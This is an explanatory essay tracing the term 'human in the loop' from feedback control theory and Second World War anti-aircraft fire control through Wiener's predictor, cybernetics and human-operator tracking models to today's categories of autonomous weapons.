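# Where the "Loop" in "Human in the Loop" Came From: Control Engineering, Simulation, Boyd's Decision Cycle and Weapon Autonomy

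## What a control loop is, and what "in the loop" means for weapons

A human-in-the-loop weapon cannot attack until a person tells it to. A human-on-the-loop weapon attacks by itself, but a person can stop it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon attacks with no person able to intervene. Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners use these terms to sort weapons by how much people take part in an attack, and often rely on them when arguing over whether to ban or regulate autonomous weapons.

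The word "loop" is older than this way of sorting weapons. Control engineers used it for a circuit that feeds a machine's results back to correct its next action, and some of the circuits they studied included a person. Builders of flight simulators, designers of guided bombs and theorists of air combat also used the word, and it is far from clear that "in the loop" means the same thing in all these fields. The engineering sense is the easiest to define.

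### Open and closed loops

*Theory of Servomechanisms* (James, Nichols and Phillips, 1947), a textbook that came out of American wartime radar research, compares two ways of running a furnace that heats a house. The owner can set a timer to run the furnace for an hour each morning, afternoon and evening in spring and autumn, and for twice as long in winter. Or the owner can fit a thermostat, which starts the furnace when the house drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit and stops it when the house rises above 72.

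The timer is an example of open-loop control. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describes the idea as "make a plan and execute it". If a window blows open or the day turns warm, the timer carries on as before because it receives no information about the temperature of the house.

A thermostat uses closed-loop control, or feedback. A sensor measures the temperature of the room, and the thermostat compares that measurement with the temperature the owner chose. The difference between the two, which engineers call the error, determines whether the furnace runs. The furnace warms the air, which changes the sensor's next reading. The air is the return path, and without it there is no loop. If somebody moves the sensor out to the garden, the thermostat still compares a measurement with a setting and switches the furnace on and off, but the furnace can no longer change the next reading,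 so the loop is open. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) calls a loop closed when systems connect in a cycle, so that each influences the other, and open when that cycle is broken.

Feedback mainly helps a machine cope with conditions nobody planned for. James and colleagues describe a naval gun turret that may weigh 200 tons and that an operator aims by turning a handwheel. Without feedback, the turret would match the handwheel only if the power supply never fluctuated, the motor pulled equally hard hot or cold, and the load never varied, which is hardly ever the case. With feedback, the machinery measures where the turret actually points, subtracts that from the angle of the handwheel, and drives the motor with the difference. If the motor weakens, the turret takes longer to reach the right angle, but the motor keeps running as long as the two angles differ.

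A powered device of this kind, which uses feedback to make a position or speed follow a command, is called a servomechanism, or servo. Engineers always used the word loosely. Ivan Getting, who wrote the opening chapter of the 1947 book, thought that people in the trade found it very hard to agree on what a servo was.

### Gain and delay

How well a closed loop behaves depends largely on its gain and its delay. Gain, or amplification, is how strongly the loop corrects an error of a given size. At a given gain, the turret might turn at five degrees per second when it is ten degrees off target and at one degree per second when it is two degrees off, so it slows down as it closes in. If every part responded instantly, the turret would never overshoot, and raising the gain would only get it to the target sooner.

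No real part responds instantly, and delay makes a loop oscillate. *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) works through the example of a shower at the end of a long pipe. The water is cold, so the bather turns up the heat. Nothing happens, so the bather turns it up further. When the hot water arrives, the bather turns the tap hard the other way, and a little later the water is freezing. Each correction is based on the temperature some seconds earlier, so the first keeps pushing the temperature up after it has reached the target, and the next, just as late, pushes it down too far.

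In Budd's equation, the temperature changes at a rate proportional to the error the bather felt one delay earlier. The outcome depends on the strength of the correction multiplied by the delay. If this product is below about 0.37, the temperature settles without swinging. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it swings for a while and then settles, and above 1.57 it never settles. Suppose water takes four seconds to travel through the pipe. If the bather's corrections change the temperature by a quarter of a degree per second for each degree of error, the product is 1 and the shower becomes comfortable after a few swings. If the bather corrects twice as strongly, the product is 2 and the temperature never settles. A shorter pipe or weaker corrections would fix this, but a loop with weak corrections lags behind anything that moves fast.

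A cleverer way to limit overshoot is to anticipate it. James and colleagues describe a ship turning to port under full rudder. If the helm returns to centre only when the ship reaches its heading, momentum carries the bow past it. Full rudder the other way then produces a second overshoot, and the swings can grow until the steering "becomes wild". A better arrangement takes account of how quickly the error is shrinking and reverses the rudder before the ship reaches its heading. Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat similarly shuts off the heat a little before the room is warm enough.

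People learn to do this too. In the 1947 textbook's example, a learner driver watches the gap between the edge of the road and some point on the bonnet, steers left when the gap gets too small and right when it gets too large, and so weaves down the road. With practice the driver also notices how fast the gap is changing, and the weaving dies away. Like the thermostat, the driver compares the actual result with the desired one. James and colleagues report that engineers sometimes called such an operator a "biomechanical link", and they expected to learn a good deal from servo theory about how the operator responds. The driver is a human in a loop in the full engineering sense, without being asked to approve anything. Information comes in through the eyes, a correction goes out through the hands, and the driver sees the result.

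A control loop that works well can also hide that it is about to fail. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports 247 flights of a small autonomous four-rotor drone, some with intact propellers and others with 10 or 15 per cent of a blade tip missing. At 10 per cent damage, the drone followed its course closely because the controller corrected for the damage. At 15 per cent it sometimes lost control in demanding flights, and at around 30 per cent it did so consistently, shooting upwards as its rotor speeds oscillated. The filters that remove vibration from the sensor signals contributed to this fragility by delaying the signals. Each rotor-speed reading did increasingly resemble the one before it, which is a statistical warning that a system is recovering more slowly from disturbances. But a human "on the loop", whose job is largely to watch,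 would have seen little sign of trouble until late if they watched only the drone's path.

### The three categories of weapon

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines three categories of weapon. A human-in-the-loop weapon is a robot that can pick targets and use force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both "without any human input or interaction". Human Rights Watch presented this as a division that people often made, and a US Air Force plan for drones had already used "on the loop" in 2009.

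In-the-loop and on-the-loop weapons differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An in-the-loop weapon holds its fire, because it may not or cannot attack without authorisation, while an on-the-loop weapon fires. The person needs enough time and information to stop it, and Human Rights Watch did not assume the person would have them. It counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. It also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, for the view that oversight is ineffective when the operator is "merely a rubber stamp".

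Approval in advance can be just as meaningless. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises little judgement, if any. Under the 2012 wording, that operator is still in the loop, because the category depends on whether a human command is necessary, not on how much thought goes into it.

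The scheme is still in use, and the boundaries between its categories are still unclear. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes in-the-loop systems as those that need a human to "complete the loop", such as a single-action pistol. It says that "on" and "out of" the loop generally differ in degree. A commander can switch on a sentry gun that then fires at anything moving in its area, and can also switch it off. *Warfare* does not count this commander as on the loop, because the gun both selects and engages its targets once it is running. Yet by the 2012 wording, an operator who stood by with the switch and had time to use it could well count as being on the loop. *Warfare* places on the loop a self-aiming rifle that picks its own moment to shoot but will not work until a human has selected the target. Human Rights Watch's definitions would more naturally put that rifle in the loop,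 since it delivers no force without a human choice.

"In the loop" is ambiguous partly because a weapon has several functions and a person may be involved in only some of them. Firlej and Taeihagh separate four: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and in some cases navigates by itself, but a human has picked the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, as they describe it, finds targets with motion detectors but leaves the trigger to a person. Both could defensibly be called human-in-the-loop weapons, but a listener would learn very little from that label about what the person does in either case.

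A definition of autonomous weapons need not mention a loop. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes them as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs.

### Which loop?

The weapon categories look odd beside the thermostat because none of the three definitions mentions a measurement of the result, a comparison with what somebody wanted, or a return path. The finger on the pistol "completes the loop" much as a switch completes an electrical circuit, because nothing happens without it. That role is important, but it differs from the driver's.

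The two vocabularies can even conflict. *Warfare* uses a car's cruise control to illustrate a human on the loop, because the driver can take over at any time. For Åström and Murray, cruise control is a standard example of a closed loop, which the machinery closes by measuring the car's speed and adjusting the throttle without the driver's help. A closed loop therefore need not include a human, and "human out of the loop" does not mean open loop, since a weapon that finds and strikes targets with nobody watching may contain many closed loops.

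When people say a human is in the loop of a weapon, they could mean any of several loops. It might be a feedback circuit, in which the person senses an error and corrects it, as the driver does. It might be a simulation that a real person steers while it runs and that returns its results to that person. It might be a guidance link, through which the person corrects the weapon's path towards a chosen point after launch. It might be a decision cycle such as John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle, and Firlej and Taeihagh mention one way of grading a machine's autonomy by how much it depends on humans to go through those four steps. Or it might be a circle of informed people, as when someone asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop".

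That last sense is further from engineering than it sounds. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone kept in the loop by a friend is included by being given news, usually with no expectation that they will act on it. A control loop is a path that returns to where it started, and it normally produces a changed action. The paper argues that people who describe AI decision systems shift from one sense to the other, so that a person who merely receives information sounds like a person who is controlling the system. It also argues that such systems have no loop for anyone to be in, because the outcome of a decision does not routinely flow back to the sources of the information behind it.

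The distinction applies to weapons better than the sweeping conclusion does. Wilson and colleagues describe systems that judge cases, and their description fits a person who approves a single strike and never learns what it hit, but not a gun crew that sees where each shell bursts and adjusts its aim for the next. That crew has a return path whether or not anyone asked for its approval to fire.

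## Anti-aircraft gunnery in the Second World War

Anti-aircraft crews could also see where their shells burst, but a shell took up to 20 seconds to get there, and nobody could steer it in flight. In 20 seconds an aircraft flying at 134 metres per second (about 300 miles per hour) covers 2,680 metres, so the crew had to aim about that far ahead of it. Crews had little time for trial and error. According to the US War Department's field manual *Antiaircraft Artillery* (1940), a bomber passing directly over a 3-inch gun at 15,000 feet and 250 miles per hour stayed within the gun's reach for two and a half minutes.

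In gunnery, "fire control" means tracking a target, calculating where to aim and pointing the gun. It does not include the decision to shoot.

### Predicting where the aircraft will be

Aiming ahead of an aircraft requires an assumption about what the pilot will do next, and the US Army assumed that he would fly straight at a constant speed. The War Department admitted that a pilot could turn, dive, climb or change speed at any moment, and that gunners could not reliably predict which he would do. But a pilot was about as likely to turn left as right, and to climb as to dive, so straight flight was the best guess on average. Bombers also generally had to fly straight as they neared their targets.

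The calculation was circular as well. To work out how far the aircraft would travel, the crew needed the shell's time of flight, but that depended on where they aimed. The solution was to guess the time of flight and then correct the guess. Suppose the aircraft is flying away from the gun and would travel 2,680 metres in the 20 seconds first guessed. If a shell would need 22 seconds to reach that point, the aircraft would have travelled 2,948 metres by then, and a shell might need 22.7 seconds to get there. Each correction is smaller than the last, and the process continues until the shell and the aircraft would reach the same point at the same time.

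### People as parts of the gun director

Crews could not do these calculations by hand while the aircraft flew past, so a machine called a gun director did them. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of feedback and computing from 1916 to 1945, examines in detail the T-6, the first anti-aircraft director that the US Army formally bought. The Sperry Gyroscope Company built it in 1930. It was a mechanical computer in a box about four feet across that turned on a pedestal.

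Two people with telescopes rode on the box. One turned a handwheel to keep the aircraft centred horizontally, and the other kept it centred vertically. A third person at a separate rangefinder supplied the aircraft's altitude. From these measurements, the machine calculated the aircraft's position on a flat map and its north-south and east-west speeds. It multiplied each speed by the estimated time of flight and added the results to the present position.

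The predicted position then went to metal cams, which machinists had cut to match the army's firing tables. The cams supplied the time of flight and corrected the aim for the shell's drop, the wind and the air density. The new time of flight went back to the prediction stage, and the cycle repeated. This process produced a compass direction, an angle of elevation and a fuze setting, which fixed how long after firing the shell would explode. The crew turned the gun to that direction and elevation, and set the fuze by hand before loading the shell.

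The T-6 needed only three measurements but took nine people to run, not counting those at the rangefinder and the guns. Most of them spent the engagement matching pointers, which meant watching two dials, one showing the actual value of a quantity and the other the desired value, and turning a crank until they agreed. One operator did this for altitude, because the rangefinder's reading appeared on a dial and someone had to crank it into the mechanism. Two more did it for the aircraft's two speeds, and another passed the predicted position on to the cams.

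Sperry's engineers knew that motors could do this work, and motors already did two of the jobs that people had done on the previous model. But the company wrote in 1930 that it was often easier to use operators "who fulfill no other function than to act as servo-motors". It stressed that the work took little skill, which mattered to an army that expected to train large numbers of people quickly. Mindell suspects that the operators contributed more than Sperry acknowledged. The measurements were noisy, and contradictory readings could jam the mechanism, so operators helped by ignoring obviously wrong movements of the pointer.

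The trackers and crank-turners were in the loop in the full engineering sense. A tracker saw the gap between the crosshair and the aircraft, turned the handwheel, and saw the gap shrink. George Philbrick, who served on the American wartime committee for fire control, described this as a process in which "the alignment error serves as datum for its own annihilation", and Mindell took his title from the phrase. But they did not approve anything. If a crank-turner let go of the crank, the shells would miss, but the gun would still be authorised to fire.

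The system as a whole was also less of a closed loop than its parts were, because the director received no information about where the shells went. The army taught its gunners to watch the bursts and adjust their aim. This closed a loop, but a slow one, and the adjustments could not affect shells already in the air.

Sperry kept replacing people with motors through the 1930s, and its next director, the T-8, needed only four operators. But manual systems remained in use into the war. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, a typical one might involve up to 14 people, from detecting the aircraft to firing the guns.

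### Wiener and Bigelow's predictor

The straight-line assumption was flawed because pilots would stop flying straight if the guns became deadly against aircraft that did. In 1940, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began work on a predictor that might cope better with the way aircraft really flew.

In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report to the government, Wiener (1942) recounts that he first tried a circuit that approximated perfect anticipation. The closer it came, the better it predicted a straight course, but the more wildly it overshot when the aircraft turned. A bather adjusting a shower tap faces much the same trade-off between strength of response and stability. Wiener concluded that he had to find the best compromise, and that this was a problem in statistics.

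His method starts with recorded tracks. It measures how closely an aircraft's movement in one second is related to its movement one second earlier, two seconds earlier and so on. From these figures Wiener calculated a set of weights, and the prediction was a weighted sum of recent positions. In the version he tested in 1942, which looked 20 seconds ahead, the sum was

predicted position = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

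where x₀ is the position now, x₁ the position one second ago, and x₁₀ the position ten seconds ago. He chose the weights to make the average squared error as small as possible. He knew that this was not quite what a gunner wants. A shell that bursts a hundred yards from the aircraft is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away, but squaring the errors makes the mile count for far more. He used the squared error because he could do the mathematics with it.

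Julian Bigelow, an engineer who joined Wiener in the project's first winter, built an apparatus to simulate flight tracks indoors. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and a person chased it with a second spot. The control set the second spot's speed rather than its position, and was designed to feel wrong in the hand so that nobody could do the task accurately. An electrical circuit then predicted the person's errors. Wiener and Bigelow adjusted the circuit using statistics from previous runs, and Wiener considered its predictions significantly successful.

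Real aircraft were harder. The army gave Wiener the recorded tracks of two flights, courses 303 and 304, and he compared his method with much simpler ones. In these simpler methods, someone picks a past position of the aircraft, called the memory point, draws a line from there to its present position and extends the line forward. Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories had proposed one that kept the same memory point for a whole stretch of tracking. Wiener also tried a memory point that always lay ten seconds in the past. In January 1943 he reported the number of predictions that would have put a shell within 40 yards of the aircraft:

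| Method | Course 303 | Course 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory point | 6 | 35 |
| Memory point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| Fixed memory point with Wiener's statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

Wiener's statistics raised the fixed-point method's total from 41 hits to 72, but moving the memory point along behind the aircraft gave 77 and took hardly any mathematics. If anything, the comparison favoured Wiener, because he had calculated his correction from the same two flights on which he tested it. He thought that a proper study would need dozens of flights or even hundreds, but he had already told the government that his methods offered no practical improvement at this range. He thought the main problem was that an aircraft has plenty of chances to change course in 20 seconds, whether or not its pilot means to. He recommended that unless his last checks turned out much better, which he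 did not expect, engineers should concentrate on making predictors easier to build and use.

### From the predictor to cybernetics

Wiener's predictor failed, but it was influential later. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, traces this influence to how Wiener had come to think about the pilot. In *The Ontology of the Enemy, an Interview with Peter Galison* (2003), he told Najafi that Wiener had no access to the pilot's mind and did not need any. If an aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, it did not matter whether the pilot, the design of the wings or the wind caused it. Wiener treated the pilot and aircraft as a single servomechanism and considered only how it responded. He then did the same with the gunner on his own side, who also had measurable lags, for example between deciding to turn the gun and moving the controls.

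In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth generalised the idea in an essay called "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes the essay's central step as treating purpose as error-correcting feedback, in animals and people as well as in servomechanisms. Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, named after the Greek word for steersman, followed in 1948. The new field used feedback loops to describe nerves, societies and computers as well as guns.

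In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the 1943 definition of purpose was so broad that it ruled nothing out. A roulette wheel with a lead weight on its rim tends towards one result, so by that definition it would seem to have a purpose. Wiener and Rosenblueth accepted that it did, but replied that the wheel was passive, whereas a guided missile actively corrects itself. Their reply preserves the distinction that matters to an engineer, but it does little to show that a person's intentions are nothing more than self-correction, which Taylor doubted.

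Galison distinguishes three wartime views of the enemy. Some Allied propaganda showed a subhuman horde, bomber crews miles up saw the people below as anonymous, and Wiener saw a cold, calculating opponent who had merged with a machine. Galison's larger claim is that Wiener, having learned to see the enemy pilot as a mechanism, came to see the gunner on his own side, and eventually everybody, the same way.

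Wiener's own reports only partly support Galison's description of a predictor that began each run with no data and learned the habits of one particular pilot. The device in the 1942 report was less adaptive. It took its settings from earlier runs, and Wiener wanted settings that would carry over from one flight to another.

Mindell starts the story earlier, in 1916, and follows four groups of engineers who worked on control before the war. Naval contractors built fire-control computers for battleships, and Sperry made gyroscopes, autopilots and gun directors. Bell engineers used feedback to keep telephone amplifiers stable, while a group at MIT modelled electrical power networks. Each group had its own idea of what a system was and what people should do in it. From 1940, a government committee paid them to work on the same guns, and their ideas partly merged and partly clashed.

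The evidence favours Mindell on when engineers began to treat people as components. Sperry was already describing its operators as substitutes for motors in 1930, ten years before Wiener tried to predict how an enemy pilot would fly. The idea of a person as part of the gun-control loop therefore owed little to cybernetics. This does not refute Galison, whose subject is how Wiener came to describe friend, enemy and machine in the same terms.

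### Radar takes over the tracking

By the time Wiener gave up on his predictor, other engineers were removing the people from the circuit. Bell Telephone Laboratories had designed an electrical director, which the army adopted in 1942 as the M-9. It did much the same calculation as Sperry's machines, but with voltages instead of cams. Small motors with feedback replaced the pointer-matchers, so the only manual work left was tracking the aircraft. In early tests the M-9 performed about as well as the Sperry directors, or slightly worse. The army ordered it anyway, largely because it needed directors quickly and Bell's manufacturing arm could produce them.

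The SCR-584, a radar developed at MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory, could follow an aircraft automatically. On earlier sets, an operator watched the echoes on a screen and turned a handwheel to keep a marker on the right one. The SCR-584 sent out a narrow beam, slightly off the centreline of its antenna, and spun it around that line 30 times a second. If the aircraft was dead centre, the echo stayed equally strong all the way round. If the aircraft drifted to one side, the echo grew stronger whenever the beam swung that way, and a servo turned the antenna until the difference disappeared. With an SCR-584 feeding an M-9 gun director, and powered drives turning the guns, the aircraft's direction and angle of elevation could pass from the radar to the gun without anybody following the aircraft by hand.

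General Frederick Pile, who led Britain's Anti-Aircraft Command, wrote in his official despatch, printed in The Gazette in 1947, that the automatic control kept a radar set on its target only after somebody had located it. He dated its first use in action to the battle against the V-1, the pilotless flying bomb that Germany launched at London from June 1944. That was probably true of his own command, but FortWiki's *SCR-584* places the radar's first combat use at Anzio, Italy, in February 1944.

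Alexander reports in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* that British and American guns at first destroyed less than 10 per cent of the V-1s they engaged. In mid-July the guns moved from the hills south of London to the coast, and over the following weeks the share rose to 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and then 74 per cent. Guns, fighters and balloons together brought down 97 of the 101 V-1s launched on 28 August, according to a Press Association report of a government briefing.

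Automatic tracking was only one reason for these results. The guns also received proximity fuzes, which set off the shell when it came near the target, so nobody had to predict the moment of detonation and set the fuze by hand. Analysts estimated that this fuze alone was seven times as lethal to V-1s as the one it replaced. Electrically driven guns were also replacing those that crews turned by hand. On the coast, crews had a clearer view and no friendly fighters in the way. V-1s were also easier to hit because they flew straight and level at a steady speed, as the directors assumed, and had no pilot to take evasive action.

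### Who decided to fire

None of this equipment determined whether to shoot. *Artillery Predictor* (Lovell, Parkinson and colleagues, 1946), the Bell engineers' patent, gives the machine's purpose as computing the fuze range and the angles of elevation and azimuth for a gun. These calculations apply equally to German and British bombers.

Officers and crews chose the targets. The War Department told them to fire first at whichever aircraft could do the most damage to the places they were defending, but also to apply its rules with common sense. The two people at the telescopes had never chosen targets, so replacing them with a radar did not change that process.

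In the V-1 campaign, too, commanders above the gun crews made much of the decision about when to fire. Before the guns moved, fighters could chase a V-1 into the gun zone, which limited when the guns could fire, and many light guns on the coast could not fire at V-1s because they stood in the fighters' area. An order of 15 July from Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, created a gun belt from 10,000 yards out to sea to 5,000 yards inland and kept fighters above 5,000 feet when they crossed it. Guns inside the belt were free to fire. Guns elsewhere could still engage enemy aircraft, but not V-1s.

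Hill gave permission in advance for a place and a kind of target, and the crews acted on it without his approving each shot. In 1944, a crew outside the belt would have been under orders to let a V-1 pass even if its radar was locked on and its gun was correctly aimed. Later automatic defensive guns connected the tracking machinery to the trigger, but that took a separate decision by the people who designed and used them.

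## Experiments that measured the human operator as a control component

Wiener and Bigelow had someone chase a spot of light to learn how an enemy pilot might fly. Other engineers used much the same task to study their own side's gunners. They wanted to know how strongly and how quickly a person corrects an error, so they could include the person in the same calculations as the motor and the gun.

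Fitts (1949) gave an example in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, a US Air Force report, that shows why measuring the operator was worthwhile. When errors are unrelated, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the machine's typical error is 10 units and the operator's is 50, the total is √(10² + 50²), or about 51. A perfect machine would reduce this only to 50. Engineers who had already refined the machine could therefore gain little more without understanding the operator.

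### The tracking task

Elkind's (1956) MIT doctoral thesis, *Characteristics of Simple Manual Control Systems*, describes a typical experiment in detail. The subject sat in front of an oscilloscope screen that showed a small dot (the target) and a slightly larger circle (the follower). The subject held a light stylus like a pencil and used it to keep the circle centred on the dot. Other experimenters used a joystick or a handle instead of a stylus.

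The display had two versions. In the pursuit version, the dot wandered from side to side and the circle moved with the subject's hand. In the compensatory version, the dot stayed in the middle of the screen, and the circle's distance from it showed the error, which is the difference between the hand's position and the target's. When the circle drifted off the dot, the subject could not see whether the target or the hand had caused it. Most of the theory deals with the compensatory display because the subject can respond only to the error, as a thermostat does.

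The target also had to be unpredictable, because people who track a slow, regular swing soon learn its rhythm and move in step with it, which hides their delay. Elkind therefore built most of his target movements by adding together 40 to 144 regular swings of different frequencies. The combined movement looked random to the subject, although Elkind knew its exact components.

He recorded the target's movement, the subject's response and the error on magnetic tape. For each frequency, he could then calculate how large the response was compared with the target's movement, and how far it lagged behind. Engineers describe an amplifier in the same way, with a transfer function, a formula that gives a component's output for any input in terms of amplification and delay.

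### Tustin's gun layers and Craik's jerky corrections

The electrical engineer Arnold Tustin had made measurements of this kind in Britain during the war. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution*, he worked for the manufacturer Metropolitan-Vickers until 1945 and lectured to a government committee in 1942 on the company's methods for designing gun controls. McRuer and Krendel's *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974) calls him the pioneer of the field but notes that American researchers at MIT and the Aberdeen Proving Ground independently made similar studies of gun tracking.

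Tustin's subjects simulated aiming a power-driven gun at a moving target while he recorded how they moved the control handle and how far off target they were. He hoped the relationship between the error and the handle movement would be roughly linear, with double the error producing double the response, because engineers could then apply the theory they already used for automatic servos.

In the results he published in 1947, the relationship was not linear, but a linear formula came close enough to be useful:

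speed of handle now = A × (error τ seconds ago) + B × (rate of change of error τ seconds ago)

A and B represent how strongly the person responds, and τ (tau) is the person's delay. The second term allows for anticipation, because the gun layer (the person who aims the gun) responded to where the error was heading as well as to its size. Tustin also showed that the delay limits accuracy however good the operator is otherwise, and he calculated that limit for several types of control.

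The formula left some of the movement unexplained. The layers' hands moved in jerks, and their responses also varied in ways that looked haphazard.

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, died in 1945, and the *British Journal of Psychology* published his two papers on the human operator in control systems in 1947 and 1948. As Gaines (1965) explained in *Discontinuities in Tracking Strategies*, Craik suggested that an operator's output is a sequence of separate "ballistic" movements, even when the target moves smoothly. In this account, the operator sees an error, makes a correction that runs to completion, and only then makes another. Craik thought that enough practice could replace these jerky movements with smooth pursuit.

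Elkind doubted that anyone had shown that people correct at intervals rather than continuously. Much of the evidence was that tracking errors tend to oscillate, but any loop with too much gain for its delay will oscillate, even if the person in it corrects continuously. The proposed interval of about half a second also seemed too long, because people can follow movements that include frequencies of one cycle per second, and someone who checked twice a second would get only two readings per cycle.

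In a later experiment, subjects tracked more smoothly when they could not see the position of their joystick. The experimenters took this as support for Craik, but acknowledged that a continuous mechanism might also explain jerky tracking. Hiding the joystick's position breaks the visual loop, which should stop the jerks whether they come from oscillation in an unstable loop or from a person's intermittent corrections.

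### How consistent the operator was

These findings would have been of little use to designers if every operator behaved differently, so Elkind had three people track the same target movements and repeat the task an hour, four hours and four days later. On the compensatory display, the size of their responses typically varied by about 3 per cent and their timing by about 3 degrees, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. The variation was somewhat greater for a different group of three using the pursuit display. Across 108 statistical comparisons, Elkind found only about five more significant differences than expected by chance.

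That is remarkably consistent, but neither the subjects nor the task was typical. All the subjects were MIT staff who knew the purpose of the experiment and had practised for about a week. Elkind had also made the apparatus as simple and comfortable as he could, because he wanted to know the best people could do.

Elkind then varied the frequencies in the target's movement. Tracking was very easy when none exceeded 0.16 cycles per second. The subjects were unwilling to attempt frequencies above 2.4 cycles per second on the compensatory display, but they went up to 4 on the pursuit display, where the task was nearly impossible. They did clearly better on the pursuit display overall, probably because they could see the target's own movement and predict where it would go next.

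The subjects' transfer functions also changed with the target's movement, so no single formula described a person in every task. Elkind therefore measured a family of formulas and looked for rules that connected them.

### The crossover model

In *Dynamic Response Of Human Operators*, a 266-page report for the US Air Force, McRuer and Krendel (1957) gathered all the published and unpublished measurements they could find and fitted simple formulas to them. They divided each operator's output into a part that a transfer function accounted for and a leftover part, which they called the remnant.

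The most useful rule from this work is the crossover model, which is based on what happens when an operator does the same task with different machines. McRuer and Krendel's 1974 account illustrates this with recordings, mostly of one professional flying instructor, who watched an error on a screen and moved a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. A computer between the stick and the screen simulated the different machines.

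In the formulas, multiplying a signal by s means taking its rate of change, and dividing by s means adding it up over time. Multiplying by e^(−τs), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, means delaying the signal by τ seconds. Yc and Yp are the transfer functions of the machine and the person, and Kc and Kp are their gains.

In one task, the stick set the speed of the output, much as the angle of a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes. The instructor moved the stick in proportion to the error 0.14 seconds earlier. In another, the stick set the acceleration, as when a pilot turns a spacecraft that has nothing to damp its rotation. The instructor then responded to how fast the error was changing, with a delay of 0.43 seconds. In a third, the stick set the position of the output directly. A different, less practised subject did this task and kept increasing the correction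 for as long as the error lasted.

| What the stick sets | Machine (Yc) | Person (Yp) | Delay (τ) | Person and machine together (Yp × Yc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kc | Kp·e^(−τs)/s | 0.18 s | KpKc·e^(−τs)/s |
| Speed | Kc/s | Kp·e^(−τs) | 0.14 s | KpKc·e^(−τs)/s |
| Acceleration | Kc/s² | Kp·s·e^(−τs) | 0.43 s | KpKc·e^(−τs)/s |

The people behaved quite differently in the three cases, but the last column always has the same form. If ωc (omega-c) stands for the two gains multiplied together, the crossover model is

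Yp × Yc = ωc·e^(−τs)/s

In words, the output changes at a rate equal to ωc times the error τ seconds earlier. When the target stands still, this is the equation Budd used for the shower, with ωc as the strength of the bather's corrections.

ωc is called the crossover frequency, and its unit is radians per second. A full swing is 2π radians, so 3 radians per second is a little under half a swing per second. The delay τ covers everything between the error appearing and the hand's response. Elkind put simple human reaction times at 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, of which the eye, the nerves and the muscles account for at most a tenth of a second. The brain takes up most of the rest, and takes longer when the task is harder.

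### Phase margin and a worked example

Engineers can use the model to calculate how close the loop is to instability. A small swing in the error travels through the person and the machine and back to the display. If it returns in step with the original swing and at least as large, it will persist or grow.

Dividing by s delays the swing by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and the person's delay adds τ × ω, where ω is the frequency of the swing. Dividing by s also changes the swing's size, so that it returns ωc/ω times as large. Swings slower than ωc therefore return larger and faster ones return smaller. At ω = ωc the swing returns the same size, which is why ωc is called the crossover frequency.

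The display shows the target minus the output, and this subtraction turns the swing upside down, which is equivalent to half a cycle, or π radians. The person and machine together therefore need to add only another π radians of lag to bring the swing back in step. At the crossover frequency they add π/2 + τωc. The amount left over is the phase margin:

phase margin = π − (π/2 + τωc) = π/2 − τωc

Suppose the delay is 0.3 seconds and the crossover frequency is 3 radians per second. Then τωc is 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees. Subtracting this from 90 degrees gives a phase margin of about 38 degrees, so the loop is stable. If the delay doubles to 0.6 seconds and the operator keeps correcting just as strongly, τωc becomes 1.8 radians, or about 103 degrees. The margin is then about minus 13 degrees, and each swing is bigger than the last.

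Halving ωc to 1.5 would restore the 38-degree margin, but at a cost in accuracy. McRuer and Krendel give a rule of thumb for a target whose movement is spread evenly over all frequencies up to some maximum, ωi:

(mean squared error) / (mean squared target movement) ≈ ⅓ × (ωi/ωc)²

If ωi is 1 radian per second, a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second gives a typical error of about 19 per cent of the target's typical movement, and a crossover frequency of 1.5 gives about 38 per cent. People who control distant machines through long signal delays face a more severe version of the same trade-off.

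The flying instructor's delay tripled between the speed control and the acceleration control, which lowers the highest stable crossover frequency from about 11 radians per second to under 4. The recordings for the acceleration control show a nearly regular wobble that was not in the target's movement, as expected from a loop with little stability margin. The figures are approximate because they came from sliding one trace over another until the two seemed to match.

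The model's accuracy matters most near the crossover frequency. At much lower frequencies, the loop corrects errors so strongly that the output follows the target almost regardless of the operator's exact response, and at much higher frequencies, feedback has little effect. Two operators could therefore differ considerably at either extreme with little effect on the loop's stability.

### Why the formula does not describe a person

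The formula ωc·e^(−τs)/s describes the human and the machine combined, not the human alone. When the machine changed, the flying instructor's behaviour changed to compensate, so the combination kept its form. Elkind reported that Lindsey Russell, another MIT student, had earlier put a filter into the loop and found that operators tried to cancel it out by developing the opposite response.

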